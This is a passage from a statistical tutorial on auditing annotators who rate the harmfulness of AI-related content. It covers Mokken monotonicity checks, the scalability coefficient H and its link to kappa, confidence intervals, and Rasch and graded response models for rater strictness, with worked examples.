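An annotator who reverses the scale, perhaps by reading 4 as "completely safe", should fail. Crișan and colleagues checked this by simulating tests of ten yes-or-no questions. They judged each question by an index called Crit, which combines the number, size and significance of the question's monotonicity violations with its scalability coefficient. When one question was reversed, Crit flagged it in 99.8% of runs with 500 test-takers and in every run with 1,000, but in only 7.2% of runs with 100. The default group size probably explains the last figure. Each group must have at least 50 people, so 100 test-takers can form two groups only if a break between rest scores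 falls exactly in the middle. Otherwise there is only one group and nothing to compare it with. An audit of 100 cases at the default settings would therefore pass almost every annotator.

Other kinds of failure vary in how easy they are to detect. In 99.2% of runs with 500 test-takers, Crit flagged a simulated question whose response function rose and then fell. In a safety pool, this could be an annotator who gives high scores to moderately harmful requests but dismisses the most extreme ones as jokes. Crit flagged a question with a quadratic response function in only 12.1% of runs, and using 1,000 test-takers did not raise that rate.

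Passing the monotonicity check therefore does not show that an annotator is informative. Wind's 20 essay raters all passed, and that result is meaningful because their plots also rose, some more steeply than others. The scalability coefficient H measures how informative an annotator is, and it is close to zero when the annotator's scores are unrelated to everyone else's.

A Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support two hypotheses, can also distinguish a rising function from a flat one. *Bayes Factors for Evaluating Latent Monotonicity in Polytomous Item Response Theory Models* (Tijmstra and Bolsinova, 2019) compares the hypothesis that the shares never fall with the hypothesis that at least one does. Five groups can be put in 120 different orders, and only one is monotonic, so the analyst starts by giving that order a probability of 1 in 120 and then calculates its probability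 given the data. If an annotator called everything safe and the five groups were the same size, all 120 orders would be equally likely and the Bayes factor would be 1, which is no evidence either way. Tijmstra and Bolsinova count the evidence as strong when the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor is at least 3, which is a factor of about 20. With five groups, the probability of the monotonic order would have to rise from under 1% to about 14% to reach that threshold.

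A version of the test that checks each score level separately was tried in simulations of a well-behaved question with five levels. It found strong support for monotonicity in 89% to 100% of runs, depending on the conditions, and never found strong evidence against it. In more than 90% of runs, it also detected a question whose scores rose and then fell. The results are encouraging for scales from 0 to 4, but the simulations had at least 200 test-takers and well-behaved companion questions.

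### When a sound annotator fails

With graded scores, the check can also report a violation when the model holds. Koopman and colleagues note that the monotone homogeneity model does not strictly imply that an annotator's scores rise with the rest score. The two excitable annotators can be used to illustrate this. Suppose that a third annotator, an excellent judge, labels the same cases and flags 10% of the mild ones and 90% of the severe ones. All three annotators satisfy the model. The third annotator's rest score is the total from the other two, and cases with a total of 4 are less often severe than cases with a total of 3. The third annotator will therefore flag 77% of the cases with a rest score of 3 but only 61% of those with a rest score of 4. With enough cases, that decrease would be statistically significant.

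Tijmstra and Bolsinova advise against a rest score made of graded scores for this reason. They suggest recoding the other annotators' scores as high or low, splitting each annotator's scores as near the middle as possible, and then counting the high ones. In the example, the analyst counts how many of the two excitable annotators gave at least a 1. For counts of 0, 1 and 2, the share of severe cases is 10%, 40% and 80%, and the third annotator's share of flags rises from 18% to 42% to 74%. Only the other annotators' scores need recoding, so the analyst can still test every level of the scale for the annotator under review.

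Recoding discards information, and van der Ark's simulations suggest that the problem it addresses is usually small. It is therefore sensible to run the ordinary check first and repeat it with recoded scores for any annotator who fails. The choice matters little in DICES-350, because so few overall labels are "unsure" that the scores are almost binary.

### Few severe cases, many tests and a shared mistake

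Dangerous content is often rare, so the check can be weakest where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose that 17 of 350 cases are truly severe, and that an annotator calls all 17 safe because they are framed as fiction. The top group must contain at least 70 cases, so the 17 share it with 53 milder ones. If the annotator flags 32 of those 53, they have flagged 46% of the whole group. If they flagged 40% of the next group down, the plot rises and the annotator passes, despite missing all 17 severe cases.

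The analyst can reduce the minimum group size, which is a setting in mokken, or look at the top of the scale separately. Comparing 0 of 17 with 32 of 53 would easily expose this annotator if the other annotators' scores had placed the 17 cases at the top. With groups of these sizes, the share has to fall by roughly 23 percentage points to reach significance, so the comparison would still miss subtler failures. Detecting them would require a larger number of severe cases.

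A large pool also requires many tests. With 104 annotators, two score levels and ten pairs of groups, the audit makes 2,080 comparisons. If every response function were flat, about 104 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. False alarms are much rarer for annotators whose scores clearly rise, because random variation would have to outweigh a real increase. When all the questions fitted the model in the simulations by Crișan and colleagues, only 0.09% had a significant violation.

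That reply works for good annotators, but weak ones remain a problem. Most false alarms will concern annotators with nearly flat functions, and an analyst may conclude that they reverse the scale when they are only guessing. Both findings justify a closer look, but only reversed scores can be corrected by recoding. Crit was meant to help by summarising the violations in one number. Crișan and colleagues found that its weights and cut-offs have no clear theoretical basis, and that in most conditions it did about as well as checking for any significant violation. It is more useful to examine the size of the decrease and see whether it recurs in a new set of cases.

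The most serious objection is that the rest score measures severity by the pool's own judgments. If every annotator thinks a certain kind of medical misinformation is harmless, cases of that kind get low rest scores, and everyone's scores rise with the rest score even though it ranks those cases wrongly. An annotator who recognised the danger would risk failing the check. Crișan and colleagues' simulations include an extreme version, in which five of the ten questions were reversed. Crit flagged the sound questions in 81.5% of runs with 500 test-takers and 87.5% with 1,000, almost exactly as often as it flagged the reversed ones, because an even split leaves no information in the scores about which half is reversed.

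Analysts can limit the damage by choosing whose scores go into the rest score. Tijmstra and Bolsinova recommend building it only from questions that are generally well behaved, which for a safety pool could mean annotators who have passed a separate quality check. Removing everyone who fails and then recalculating is riskier. This improves the rest score if those removed are careless, but if they are a minority with better judgment, each round of removal makes the majority's mistake harder to find.

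A pool of annotators can also pass the check while judging more than one thing. Koopman and colleagues cite work by Ellis and Sijtsma showing that a broad family of checks, which includes this one for binary labels, cannot distinguish one latent variable from several. If violent cases also tend to be biased, annotators who attend to either may all have rising functions. To learn whether the pool orders cases correctly by severity, the analyst needs an outside measure, such as expert labels, though experts can share mistakes too.

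## Scalability: how often annotators contradict a common ordering

Mokken's scalability coefficient, H, measures how much each annotator's scores help to rank the cases, which the monotonicity check does not measure. It compares how often annotators contradict a common ordering with how often they would do so by chance. The psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed the original coefficient in the 1940s, and Mokken adapted it for pairs of questions, single questions and whole scales.

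### Guttman errors in binary labels

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 requests as safe or unsafe, and the stricter one flags 40 while the more lenient one flags 30. If they order the requests by severity in the same way and make no mistakes, the 30 are all among the 40. A request that only the lenient annotator flags therefore contradicts a common ordering. This is called a *Guttman error*, after the social scientist Louis Guttman, whose model of a perfect scale does not allow such pairs of labels. A request that only the strict annotator flags is consistent with a common ordering, because its severity may lie between the two annotators' thresholds.

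For annotators *i* and *j*, let F_ij be the number of Guttman errors and E_ij the number expected if their labels were unrelated. Then:

H_ij = 1 − F_ij / E_ij

The annotators in the first kappa example have these same flag rates of 40% and 30%, and they agree on 70% of cases. Out of 100 requests, both flag 20, the strict annotator alone flags 20, and the lenient annotator alone flags 10, which are the errors. The strict annotator passes 60% of the requests, so we would expect 18 of the lenient annotator's 30 flags to be errors by chance. H is therefore 1 − 10/18, or 0.44.

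H is 1 when there are no errors and 0 when there are as many as chance would produce. A negative value means more errors than chance would produce, which can happen under the monotone homogeneity model only through sampling error. A positive value is consistent with the model but does not establish it. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2017) point out in *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* that multidimensional, locally dependent or non-monotone data can also produce positive values, especially small ones.

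H is undefined for an annotator who calls everything safe, because the observed errors and the errors expected by chance are both zero. Such annotators also pass the monotonicity check, so the analyst has to find them by checking how often each annotator uses each label.

The coefficient H can also be erratic when two annotators flag at very different rates. Suppose one flags 90 of 100 requests and the other flags a single request at random. H averages 0, as it should for a random annotator, but any single audit has a 90% chance of producing a perfect score of 1 and a 10% chance of producing −9.

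### Weighted errors in graded scores

On a scale from 0 to 3, each annotator has three steps to pass: a score of at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3. The analyst puts the six steps of two annotators in order, from the one they pass most often to the one they pass least often. For B and D in the invented table, the order is:

| Step | Cases that pass it |
|---|---|
| D gives at least 1 | 6 |
| D gives at least 2 | 4 |
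| B gives at least 1 | 4 |
| D gives at least 3 | 2 |
| B gives at least 2 | 2 |
| B gives at least 3 | 0 |

Tied steps can go in either order without changing H, according to *Bias in Point Estimates and Standard Errors of Mokken's Scalability Coefficients* (Kuijpers, van der Ark and colleagues, 2016).

A pair of scores is a Guttman error if it passes a rarer step but fails a more common one. Some errors are worse than others, so each is weighted by the number of pairs of steps for which this happens. In case 7, for example, B gives a 2 and D gives a 1. The case passes B's first step but fails D's second, which is more common. It also passes B's second step but fails D's second and third, which are both more common. The weight is therefore 3. Case 5 has a weight of 2, case 3 has a weight of 1, and the other cases contain no errors, so the total is 6. If B's and D's scores were unrelated,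 the expected total would be 7, so H is 1 − 6/7, or 0.14.

There is an equivalent calculation that does not require counting errors:

H_ij = Cov(X_i, X_j) / Cov_max(X_i, X_j)

The covariance measures how much two annotators' scores rise and fall together. Its maximum is the largest value possible given how often each annotator uses each score, and the analyst can find it by sorting both sets of scores from lowest to highest and pairing them in order. For B and D, the observed covariance is 0.125 and the maximum is 0.875, and dividing the first by the second again gives 0.14. The coefficient measures only how the two sets of scores line up and takes their harshness as given.

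### Results for annotators A to D

An annotator's own coefficient, H_j, combines all the pairs that include that annotator:

H_j = 1 − Σ F_ij / Σ E_ij, over all annotators i other than j

The pool's coefficient, H, uses the same formula with sums over every pair. The four annotators get these results:

| | With A | With B | With C | With D | Own coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
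| B | 1 | – | 1 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 | – | 0.10 |

All four annotators passed the monotonicity check, but H_j singles out D, whose scores are almost unrelated to everyone else's. H_j can be written as the covariance between an annotator's scores and the rest score, divided by its maximum. It measures how strongly the scores rise with the rest score, while the monotonicity check looks only for falls. *Scalability Coefficients for Two-Level Polytomous Item Scores* (Crisan, van de Pol and van der Ark, 2016) describes H_j as a nonparametric counterpart of the discrimination parameter, which sets the steepness of the curve in some parametric models. The paper also defines separate within-rater and between-rater versions for raters who answer several questions about each subject.

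D also lowers the other annotators' coefficients. Without D, A, B and C would each have an H_j of 1. C's coefficient falls the most because the pair C and D has an H of 0 and a large weight. Each pair is weighted by its expected number of errors, which tends to be higher for annotators who use both ends of the scale.

C scores well despite using only two of the four levels. C's labels contain no information about which of cases 1 to 4 is worst, or which of cases 5 to 8 is. Ties do not lower H, because they contradict no ordering. A developer training a reward model on fine differences in severity would learn more from A's labels than from C's, but both annotators would have an H of 1 with any well-ordered colleague.

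The pool's H is 0.54, which counts as "strong" by the usual convention even though one of the four annotators is nearly useless. Uninformative annotators are even easier to miss in a larger pool. Suppose 104 annotators all use the scores equally often, 95 of them have an H of 0.60 with each other, and the other nine answer at random. The pool's H is still just above 0.50.

Mokken's full definition of a scale, as Sijtsma and van der Ark set it out, protects against this by requiring every pair to have a coefficient above 0 and every H_j to reach a minimum, usually 0.3. The pair CD fails the first condition, and D fails the second. Sijtsma and van der Ark analysed a 14-item personality questionnaire with an overall H of 0.36, high enough for a "weak" scale. But two pairs of items had negative coefficients, so the 14 items did not form a scale.

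### H is kappa divided by its maximum

Warrens (2008) shows in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables* that, for binary labels, H equals kappa divided by the largest kappa that the two annotators' label frequencies allow.

The proof is short. Let *p* be the share of cases that the stricter annotator flags, *q* the share that the more lenient one flags, and *a* the share that both flag. Observed agreement and chance agreement are:

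P_o = a + (1 − p − q + a) = 1 − p − q + 2a

P_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq

Kappa is therefore:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = 2(a − pq) / (1 − P_e)

If *p* and *q* stay fixed, so does P_e, and kappa depends only on *a*. The two annotators cannot both flag more cases than the lenient one flags, so *a* is at most *q*. Putting *q* in place of *a* gives the maximum, and dividing kappa by it gives:

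κ / κ_max = (a − pq) / (q − pq)

For H, the share of cases with Guttman errors is q − a, and the expected share is q(1 − p), or q − pq. So:

H = 1 − (q − a) / (q − pq) = (a − pq) / (q − pq)

Kappa divided by its maximum equals H. In the example with 100 requests, kappa is 0.35 and its maximum is 0.78, which gives 0.44, the same H as before. If both annotators flag equally often, they could in principle agree on every case, so the maximum kappa is 1 and H equals kappa.

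Quadratic weighted kappa has the same relationship to H for graded scores. It equals twice the covariance divided by a quantity that depends only on each annotator's own scores, so dividing it by its maximum gives the observed covariance divided by the largest possible covariance, which is H. Annotators B and E both had a weighted kappa of 0.70 with A, but their values of H differ. E reverses A's order on three pairs of cases but uses each score as often as A does, so the maximum is 1 and H is also 0.70. B shares A's ordering but is more lenient, which limits weighted kappa to 0.70. B reaches that limit, so H is 1.

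Whether this is an advantage depends on what the labels are for. Warrens concludes that H is not a logical choice for measuring agreement between raters, because two people who use a label at different rates do not fully agree and so should not get a perfect score. That objection is decisive if a company blocks content on one annotator's word, but it matters little if the company needs only a ranking.

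Because H ignores differences in strictness, it can miss mistakes that look exactly like leniency. Suppose an annotator, like the one in the earlier example, fails to flag the 17 most severe of 350 cases. If a colleague flags 175 cases, including those 17, and the annotator flags the other 158, then H is 1 because the colleague flagged everything the annotator did. The mistake lowers H only when the annotator is compared with someone more lenient, so it could go undetected in a pool with no very lenient members. If another colleague flags just the 50 worst cases, and the annotator flags 33 of them, there are 17 errors against an expected 27.4, and H is 0.38.

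H also behaves like kappa when harm is rare. For the two annotators who agreed only on the 90 safe cases, H equals kappa, at about −0.05, because the two flag equally often. That figure does not measure how well they would order a more varied set of cases.

### The cut-offs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5

Mokken proposed that a set of questions with an H below 0.3 should not count as a scale, and that a scale is weak from 0.3 to 0.4, medium from 0.4 to 0.5, and strong from 0.5 upwards. His 1971 book applied the method to political research, and most later studies have applied it to attitude, personality and other psychological questionnaires. Wind warns that the cut-offs may not mean the same thing for educational tests, especially when raters supply the scores, and that researchers have not studied this thoroughly.

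The 20 essay raters in Wind's data had a pool H of 0.77, with individual coefficients from 0.74 to 0.82. A new rater with an H_j of 0.50 would be far less consistent than any of them but would still be classed as "strong". For two annotators who flag equally often, an H of 0.50 equals a kappa of 0.50, which many annotation projects would reject as unreliable because it is below 0.667. The two thresholds come from different fields, and neither was designed for harm labels.

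Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen (1986), in *The Mokken Scale*, compare the lower bound of 0.3 for H to a significance level, which is also arbitrary to some extent. They see no way to derive a minimum from Mokken's model, which requires only that H is not negative. Sijtsma and van der Ark treat the bound as the researcher's choice and recommend trying a range of values when using H to select sets of questions. When the table is transposed to compute a coefficient for each person, Wind notes that several scholars recommend a minimum of 0.

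In a safety audit, comparing annotators' H_j values with each other is more informative than comparing them with a fixed cut-off. D's 0.10 stands out because the other three score 0.64 or more on the same cases. An H_j of 0.35 could be normal in a crowd judging subtle bias, but it could be a sign of carelessness among trained raters who share detailed guidelines.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

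A different sample of cases would give a different H, so any comparison needs a margin of error. Kuijpers, van der Ark and Croon observe in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for scalability coefficients in Mokken scale analysis* that researchers routinely compare sample values with Mokken's guidelines, although a valid assessment must account for standard errors.

Their method starts by counting how often each complete pattern of scores occurs. It then expresses H as a function of those counts and uses the function's derivatives to work out how sampling variation in the counts affects H. Statisticians call this the delta method. The R package mokken reports the resulting standard errors, and the usual 95% confidence interval is:

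H ± 1.96 × SE

These intervals can change how a scale is classified. Seven of the items in Sijtsma and van der Ark's questionnaire measured social inhibition and had an H of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.02. The interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.56, so they called the scale medium rather than strong. Intervals also give analysts a reason not to rank annotators by small differences. Each of Wind's essay raters had a coefficient with a standard error of about 0.02. The highest coefficient, 0.82, has an interval from 0.78 to 0.86, and the two lowest, both 0.74, have intervals from 0.70 to 0.78. The other 17 raters had coefficients between 0.75 and 0.80, too close together for their order to mean much.

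The usual confidence interval works badly near H's maximum of 1. An H of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.04 would have an interval from 0.87 to 1.03, which includes impossible values. *Range-preserving confidence intervals and significance tests for scalability coefficients* (Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark, 2021) calculates the interval for −log(1 − H), which has no upper limit, and then converts the endpoints back to H. This gives an interval from 0.76 to 0.99 in the example. In the paper's simulations, the two methods gave similar results for most values of H, but the new one was more accurate above 0.7, where Wind's raters are.

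Neither method is reliable with a very small sample. When the estimated H is exactly 1, the estimated standard error is 0, so the software would report no uncertainty about the pair AB after only eight cases. This can also happen in larger samples: with 100 simulated test-takers and a true H of 0.98, about a tenth of the runs produced an estimate of practically 1 and a standard error of practically 0.

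Small samples also push H slightly upwards. The analyst uses the observed scores to decide which steps are more common, and Koopman notes in *Weighted Guttman Errors* that the resulting weights can be wrong when the sample is small or two steps are almost equally common. If two binary annotators are equally strict in the long run, one will probably flag a few more cases than the other in any given sample and appear stricter. The cases flagged only by the apparently more lenient annotator then count as errors, and these are always the smaller of the two groups of disagreements. Kuijpers and colleagues simulated two equally popular yes-or-no questions with a true H of 0.29. The estimate was too high by 0.04 on average with 50 test-takers and by 0.01 with 500.

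The standard errors were accurate in these simulations, but the intervals were sometimes too narrow. With ten equally popular yes-or-no questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. With ten five-level questions and at least 200 test-takers, they contained it about 94% of the time. For a graded harm scale, that coverage is accurate enough for most decisions.

### How H depends on the cases

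A high H can come from either good annotators or an easy set of cases. Roskam and colleagues argue that H depends on three things: how steeply the response functions rise, how far apart the questions are in difficulty, and how much the people being measured vary. In a safety audit, these correspond to how sharply annotators respond to severity, how much they differ in strictness, and how much the cases vary in severity. Only the first concerns annotator quality. If all the cases are equally severe, H is 0 even for excellent annotators, because the cases have no differences in severity to order.

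Kuijpers and colleagues simulated pairs of yes-or-no questions with S-shaped response functions. When half the test-takers said yes to each question, H was 0.17, 0.29 or 0.39, depending on how steep the functions were. In this model, doubling the steepness has the same effect as doubling the spread of the people measured. The same two annotators could therefore have an H of 0.17 on one set of cases and 0.39 on another set twice as varied.

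Differences in strictness can also raise H. With the middle level of steepness, H was 0.29 when 50% said yes to each question, and 0.40 when 59% said yes to one and 41% to the other. H rises because a case has to be misjudged more seriously to produce a Guttman error when the two thresholds are far apart.

The mix of cases can change when a developer moves from a test set to real traffic. Suppose two annotators each flag 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, independently. If half the cases are severe, H is 0.36. If only 10% are severe, H is 0.17. The annotators are equally good in both settings, but the first result would count as a weak scale and the second as no scale.

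Obvious cases can also hide poor judgment on difficult ones. Imagine 200 requests, of which 50 are plainly harmless, 50 are plainly dangerous and 100 are borderline. Two annotators get all the obvious ones right and each toss a coin for every borderline one. Their H is 0.50, the threshold for "strong", although they share no ordering of the borderline cases, where safety systems are most likely to fail. On those cases alone, their H would be about 0. It therefore makes sense to report H separately for the borderline cases, and to decide which cases are borderline before the annotators see them.

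Roskam and colleagues also object that selecting questions by H can make a test less reliable, because many questions with shallow response functions can together produce a reliable total even though each has a low coefficient. The same applies to the annotators who flag 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. Fifty of them together give mild cases about 10 flags on average and severe ones about 40, with a standard deviation of less than 3 in each group, so the totals separate the two kinds of case almost perfectly. But when 10% of the cases are severe, every annotator's H_j is 0.17, and a rule that required at least 0.3 would reject all 50.

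Crisan and colleagues cite Mokken, Lewis and Sijtsma's *Rejoinder to "The Mokken Scale"* (1986) for the view that H reflects how accurately sum scores order people. On this view, it is appropriate that H depends on the people measured, because people who are all alike are harder to order accurately. Sijtsma and van der Ark similarly argue that a model can fit well even if some questions barely distinguish between people, so researchers need a separate measure of how useful each question is in the population being studied. Their example is a calculus question, which would be unsuitable for a primary school but might work well among graduates.

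The reply justifies using H to describe how a particular pool judges a particular set of cases, but not as a fixed property of an annotator. H can also be a poor guide to the accuracy of the totals when there are many annotators, as the pool of 50 shows. Kappa depends on the cases too. It equals H when two annotators flag equally often, so it would also fall from 0.36 to 0.17 in the example above.

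Comparisons are therefore safest between annotators who have scored the same cases, so a developer comparing two pools can give both a common set. Comparing harm categories is harder because the cases necessarily differ. If annotators have a lower H for bias than for violence, they may find bias harder to judge, or the bias cases in the sample may have been closer together in severity.

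## Parametric models and whether one strictness number is enough

When only a few annotators rate each case, one case may average higher than another because it is more harmful or because its annotators were stricter. A parametric item response model is meant to separate these two explanations. It gives the response functions a fixed mathematical form, estimates how strict each annotator is, and adjusts the scores to compensate. The simplest models describe each annotator's strictness with one number. This is reasonable if an annotator who is stricter than a colleague about mild cases is also stricter about severe ones, and by a similar amount.

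### Thresholds and discrimination

The psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced the *graded response model* in 1969. It gives the probability that annotator *j* scores a case of severity θ at *k* or higher as:

P(X_j ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j (θ − b_jk)))

The *threshold*, b_jk, is the severity at which the annotator has an even chance of giving at least a *k*. An annotator who scores from 0 to 3 has three thresholds. Strict annotators have low thresholds because they give high scores even to cases that are not very harmful. The model has no separate number for strictness, but the average of an annotator's thresholds can serve as one.

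*Discrimination*, a_j, measures how sharply the annotator responds to severity. With a discrimination of 1, the probability rises from 27% one unit below the threshold to 73% one unit above it. With a discrimination of 3, it rises from 5% to 95%. With a discrimination of 0, the functions are flat, as they are for someone who scores at random.

In the invented table, A and B would both have high discrimination, and B's thresholds would be higher than A's. C's three thresholds would almost coincide, somewhere between cases 4 and 5, because C jumps straight from 0 to 3. D's discrimination would be close to 0.

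### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, does have a separate number for strictness. A facet is anything that affects the scores, such as the case, the harm category or the annotator. Written for harm scores, the model is:

ln(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n + λ_j − δ_i − τ_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that case *n* gets a *k* rather than a *k* − 1 from annotator *j* in harm category *i*. On the right, θ_n is the severity of the case and λ_j is the strictness of the annotator. The term δ_i is larger for categories in which high scores are harder to get, and τ_k is the threshold between scores *k* − 1 and *k*. The unit is the logit, and each additional logit of strictness multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

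Most published versions subtract the annotator's term, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do for AI-written summaries, because a harsh judge of quality gives low scores. The model here adds the term because annotators are rating harm, and a harsh judge gives higher scores.

The model has no term for discrimination, so it assumes that all annotators respond to severity equally sharply and gives their scores equal weight. As a result, when every annotator has scored every case, the adjusted severities rank the cases in the same order as the sum scores. Adjusting DICES-350 this way could not change the ranking of its conversations. The adjustment can change a ranking only when different cases have different annotators.

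A more flexible version replaces τ_k with τ_jk, which gives each annotator their own thresholds. An annotator who avoids both ends of the scale has widely spaced thresholds, since a case must be very mild to get their lowest score and very severe to get their highest. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure this habit, known as centrality, by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds.

### What a failed Mokken check rules out

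Both models assume a single latent variable and local independence, as Mokken's does. They also imply monotonicity. In the graded response model, the probability of scoring at least *k* rises with θ whenever discrimination is positive. Monotonicity is less obvious in the Rasch model because it compares neighbouring scores. *Adjacent-Categories Mokken Models for Rater-Mediated Assessments* classifies Mokken's graded models, by contrast, as cumulative because they use the probability of scoring at least *k*. But in the Rasch model, a more severe case makes the higher of any two neighbouring scores more likely relative to the lower, so the probability of scoring at least *k* must also rise.

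A real violation of Mokken's model therefore rules out both, but an analyst should first exclude sampling error and the false decreases that graded rest scores can cause. A model with several latent variables could still fit.

Passing Mokken's checks does not show that a parametric model fits, because many rising curves don't have the shape such a model requires. Suppose an annotator flags 5%, 25%, 60%, 70% and 70% of the cases in five groups of increasing severity. The annotator recognises open threats but always misses coded ones, which make up 30% of the worst cases. These shares never fall, so the annotator passes. But both models use an S-shaped curve that keeps rising towards 100%, while this annotator's curve levels off at 70%.

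Some researchers therefore use Mokken's method as a first screen. *Measure of activity performance of the hand (MAP-Hand) questionnaire*, a study of people with rheumatoid arthritis, looked for questions with an H below 0.3 before applying a Rasch model, on the grounds that such questions discriminate too weakly to fit it.

### Invariant rater ordering

Monotonicity compares different cases scored by the same annotator. *Invariant rater ordering* compares different annotators scoring the same case. It holds when the annotators can be numbered from most lenient to strictest so that, at every severity θ:

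E(X_1 | θ) ≤ E(X_2 | θ) ≤ … ≤ E(X_J | θ)

E(X_j | θ) is the average score that annotator *j* would give to cases of severity θ. If the condition holds, the annotators' average-score curves never cross, and "stricter" means the same thing for mild and severe cases. For yes-or-no labels, the condition is the extra requirement of Mokken's second model, the double monotonicity model.

With graded scores, the average can hide differences at individual score levels. One annotator may be more likely than another to give at least a 1 but less likely to give a 3. Their average scores can then cross even if their response functions don't cross at any single score level.

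Wind (2014), in *Evaluating Rater-Mediated Assessments with Rasch Measurement Theory and Mokken Scaling*, describes a check for graded scores that works on pairs of raters:

1. Find which of the two gives the higher average score over all cases.
2. Group the cases by their rest score, here the sum of the scores from everyone except these two.
3. Compare the pair's average scores within each group.
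4. If the order is reversed in any group, test whether the difference is statistically significant.

A pool of 104 annotators has 5,356 pairs, so some reversals will be significant by chance. *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* describes the usual practice with questionnaires of removing violating questions one at a time until no significant violation remains. The analyst then computes H^T, the scalability coefficient of the transposed table, to measure how accurately the remaining questions can be ordered. The cut-offs are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the same as for H.

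A pool can pass every monotonicity check and still lack a clear order of strictness. *A Mokken scale analysis of the Kessler-6 screening measure* examined answers from 6,450 older people in China to six questions about psychological distress. None of the questions violated monotonicity, but H^T was only 0.09 and two questions showed signs of changing places in the order. Several of the response functions were almost identical, so H^T was low partly because some questions were too similar to put in order. In a safety pool, a low H^T for that reason would be good news, because equally strict annotators need no correction.

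H cannot detect crossing either. In the invented table, A and C have an H of 1 with each other, and both average 1.5. But A is stricter on the mild cases (1 to 4), averaging 0.5 to C's 0, and C is stricter on the severe cases (5 to 8), averaging 3 to A's 2.5. A Rasch model with shared thresholds would give A and C the same strictness because their totals are equal.

For yes-or-no labels, the simplest Rasch model requires annotators to keep a stable order of strictness and the gap between any two of them to be the same number of logits at every severity. Suppose one annotator flags 10% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones, while another flags 20% and 90%. The second is stricter in both cases, so their order is stable. But the second annotator's odds of flagging are 2.25 times the first's for mild cases and 9 times for severe ones, so a single strictness number for each annotator cannot describe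 both gaps.

More flexible models don't guarantee a stable order. Curves in the graded response model cross whenever two yes-or-no annotators differ in discrimination. Curves in the Rasch version with personal thresholds can also cross. For example, suppose two annotators score from 0 to 2, one with thresholds at −2 and 2 logits and the other at −1 and 1. For a case of severity −2, the first annotator's average score is 0.51 and the second's is 0.29. For a case of severity 2, the averages are 1.49 and 1.71. Both sets of thresholds average 0, so the two annotators have the same overall strictness, but each is stricter over half of the range.

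### Correcting scores when the curves cross

The simplest correction subtracts a constant from a strict annotator's scores. Suppose annotator F scores 0.5 points higher than annotator G on average, over a set of cases that is half mild and half severe. If F is 0.5 points higher in both halves, subtracting 0.5 from F's scores removes the difference. But F might be 1.5 points higher on mild cases and 0.5 points lower on severe ones, which gives the same average gap. Subtracting 0.5 then leaves F a full point higher than G on mild cases and a full point lower on severe ones, so the correction makes F look more lenient on the cases that matter most. Subtracting in logits would keep the adjusted scores within the scale but would not solve this problem.

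Crossing also weakens comparisons between annotators who share no cases. Suppose F scores one point higher than a third annotator on their shared cases, and the third annotator scores half a point higher than G on a different set. A model with constant gaps would estimate that F is about a point and a half stricter than G. If F and the third annotator shared only mild cases, that estimate may be badly wrong for severe ones, and the data contain no direct comparison of F and G that would reveal the mistake.

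An overall strictness number can be misleading even when the developer cares about only one cut-off. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the many-facet model so that a rater's harshness can differ from one score level to another. In a simulation and in real data, these differences changed the distribution of scores and some pass-or-fail decisions. A developer that blocks every case scored 2 or higher needs to know how readily each annotator moves from a 1 to a 2, and the annotator's average strictness may not show this.

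### Essays, summaries, conversations and veterinary claims

Wind's 2014 study applied both approaches to 20 raters who had scored essays by 365 students in four areas of writing. The many-facet Rasch model placed the raters between −0.56 logits for the most lenient and 0.73 for the harshest, each with a standard error of about 0.05. Those two raters' average scores were 1.86 and 1.52, a fairly small gap in raw points but far too large to be chance.

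The study also reports how well each rater fits the model. For each score *x*, the analyst subtracts the score the model expects and divides by the standard deviation the model predicts. *Outfit* is the average of the squares of these values:

Outfit = (1/N) Σ (x − E)² / Var

*Infit* instead divides the sum of the squared differences by the sum of the predicted variances, which gives less weight to unexpected scores on very mild or very severe cases. A value of 1 means the scores are as variable as the model predicts. Wind treats values above about 1.20 as a sign of haphazard scoring and values below about 0.80 as a sign of suspiciously predictable scoring. By that standard, four of the 20 raters had outfit values that were too high and three had values that were too low.

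In Wind's 2017 module, which appears to use the same essays, all 20 raters passed the monotonicity check and had an H_j of at least 0.74. These results are compatible with the fit statistics because a rater can order essays very well and still be more or less predictable than a model with equal discrimination allows. The 2014 study concludes that Mokken and Rasch indices provide related but slightly different information, and that the Mokken indices can supplement the Rasch ones.

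Another dataset in the 2014 study shows what they can add. It has scores for 8,620 students on four written-answer questions in an Alaskan school examination. The partial credit model fitted well on average, with an outfit of 0.96, and H was high at 0.58. But when Wind plotted girls and boys separately, the curves for the two lowest score categories overlapped among students with high rest scores. The two categories gave redundant information about those students, which neither overall statistic had shown.

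Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish asked whether adjusting for differences between raters changes which AI systems rank best. Fifteen raters had given 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles, using four seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI systems trained in different ways. By raw average, the best AI system was T5, a large model trained on example summaries, and the best system trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The raw average had understated the leading system's quality because its raters included several harsh ones and one, Rater 10, who kept to the middle of the scale.

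The result shows that raters can change a ranking, but it is weaker evidence that the new ranking is right. A simpler model with no rater terms also moved the leading feedback-trained system from third to second, so part of the change came from how the models treat the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model to each system, because a joint model that included the system as a facet could not be estimated. Averages from separate fits are comparable only if the fits share a zero point. The same rater's estimated harshness also varied from system to system. Some of that variation is probably noise from small samples, but it is not what we would expect if each rater had one fixed level of harshness. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept, and they had no independent measure of quality to test the new ranking against.

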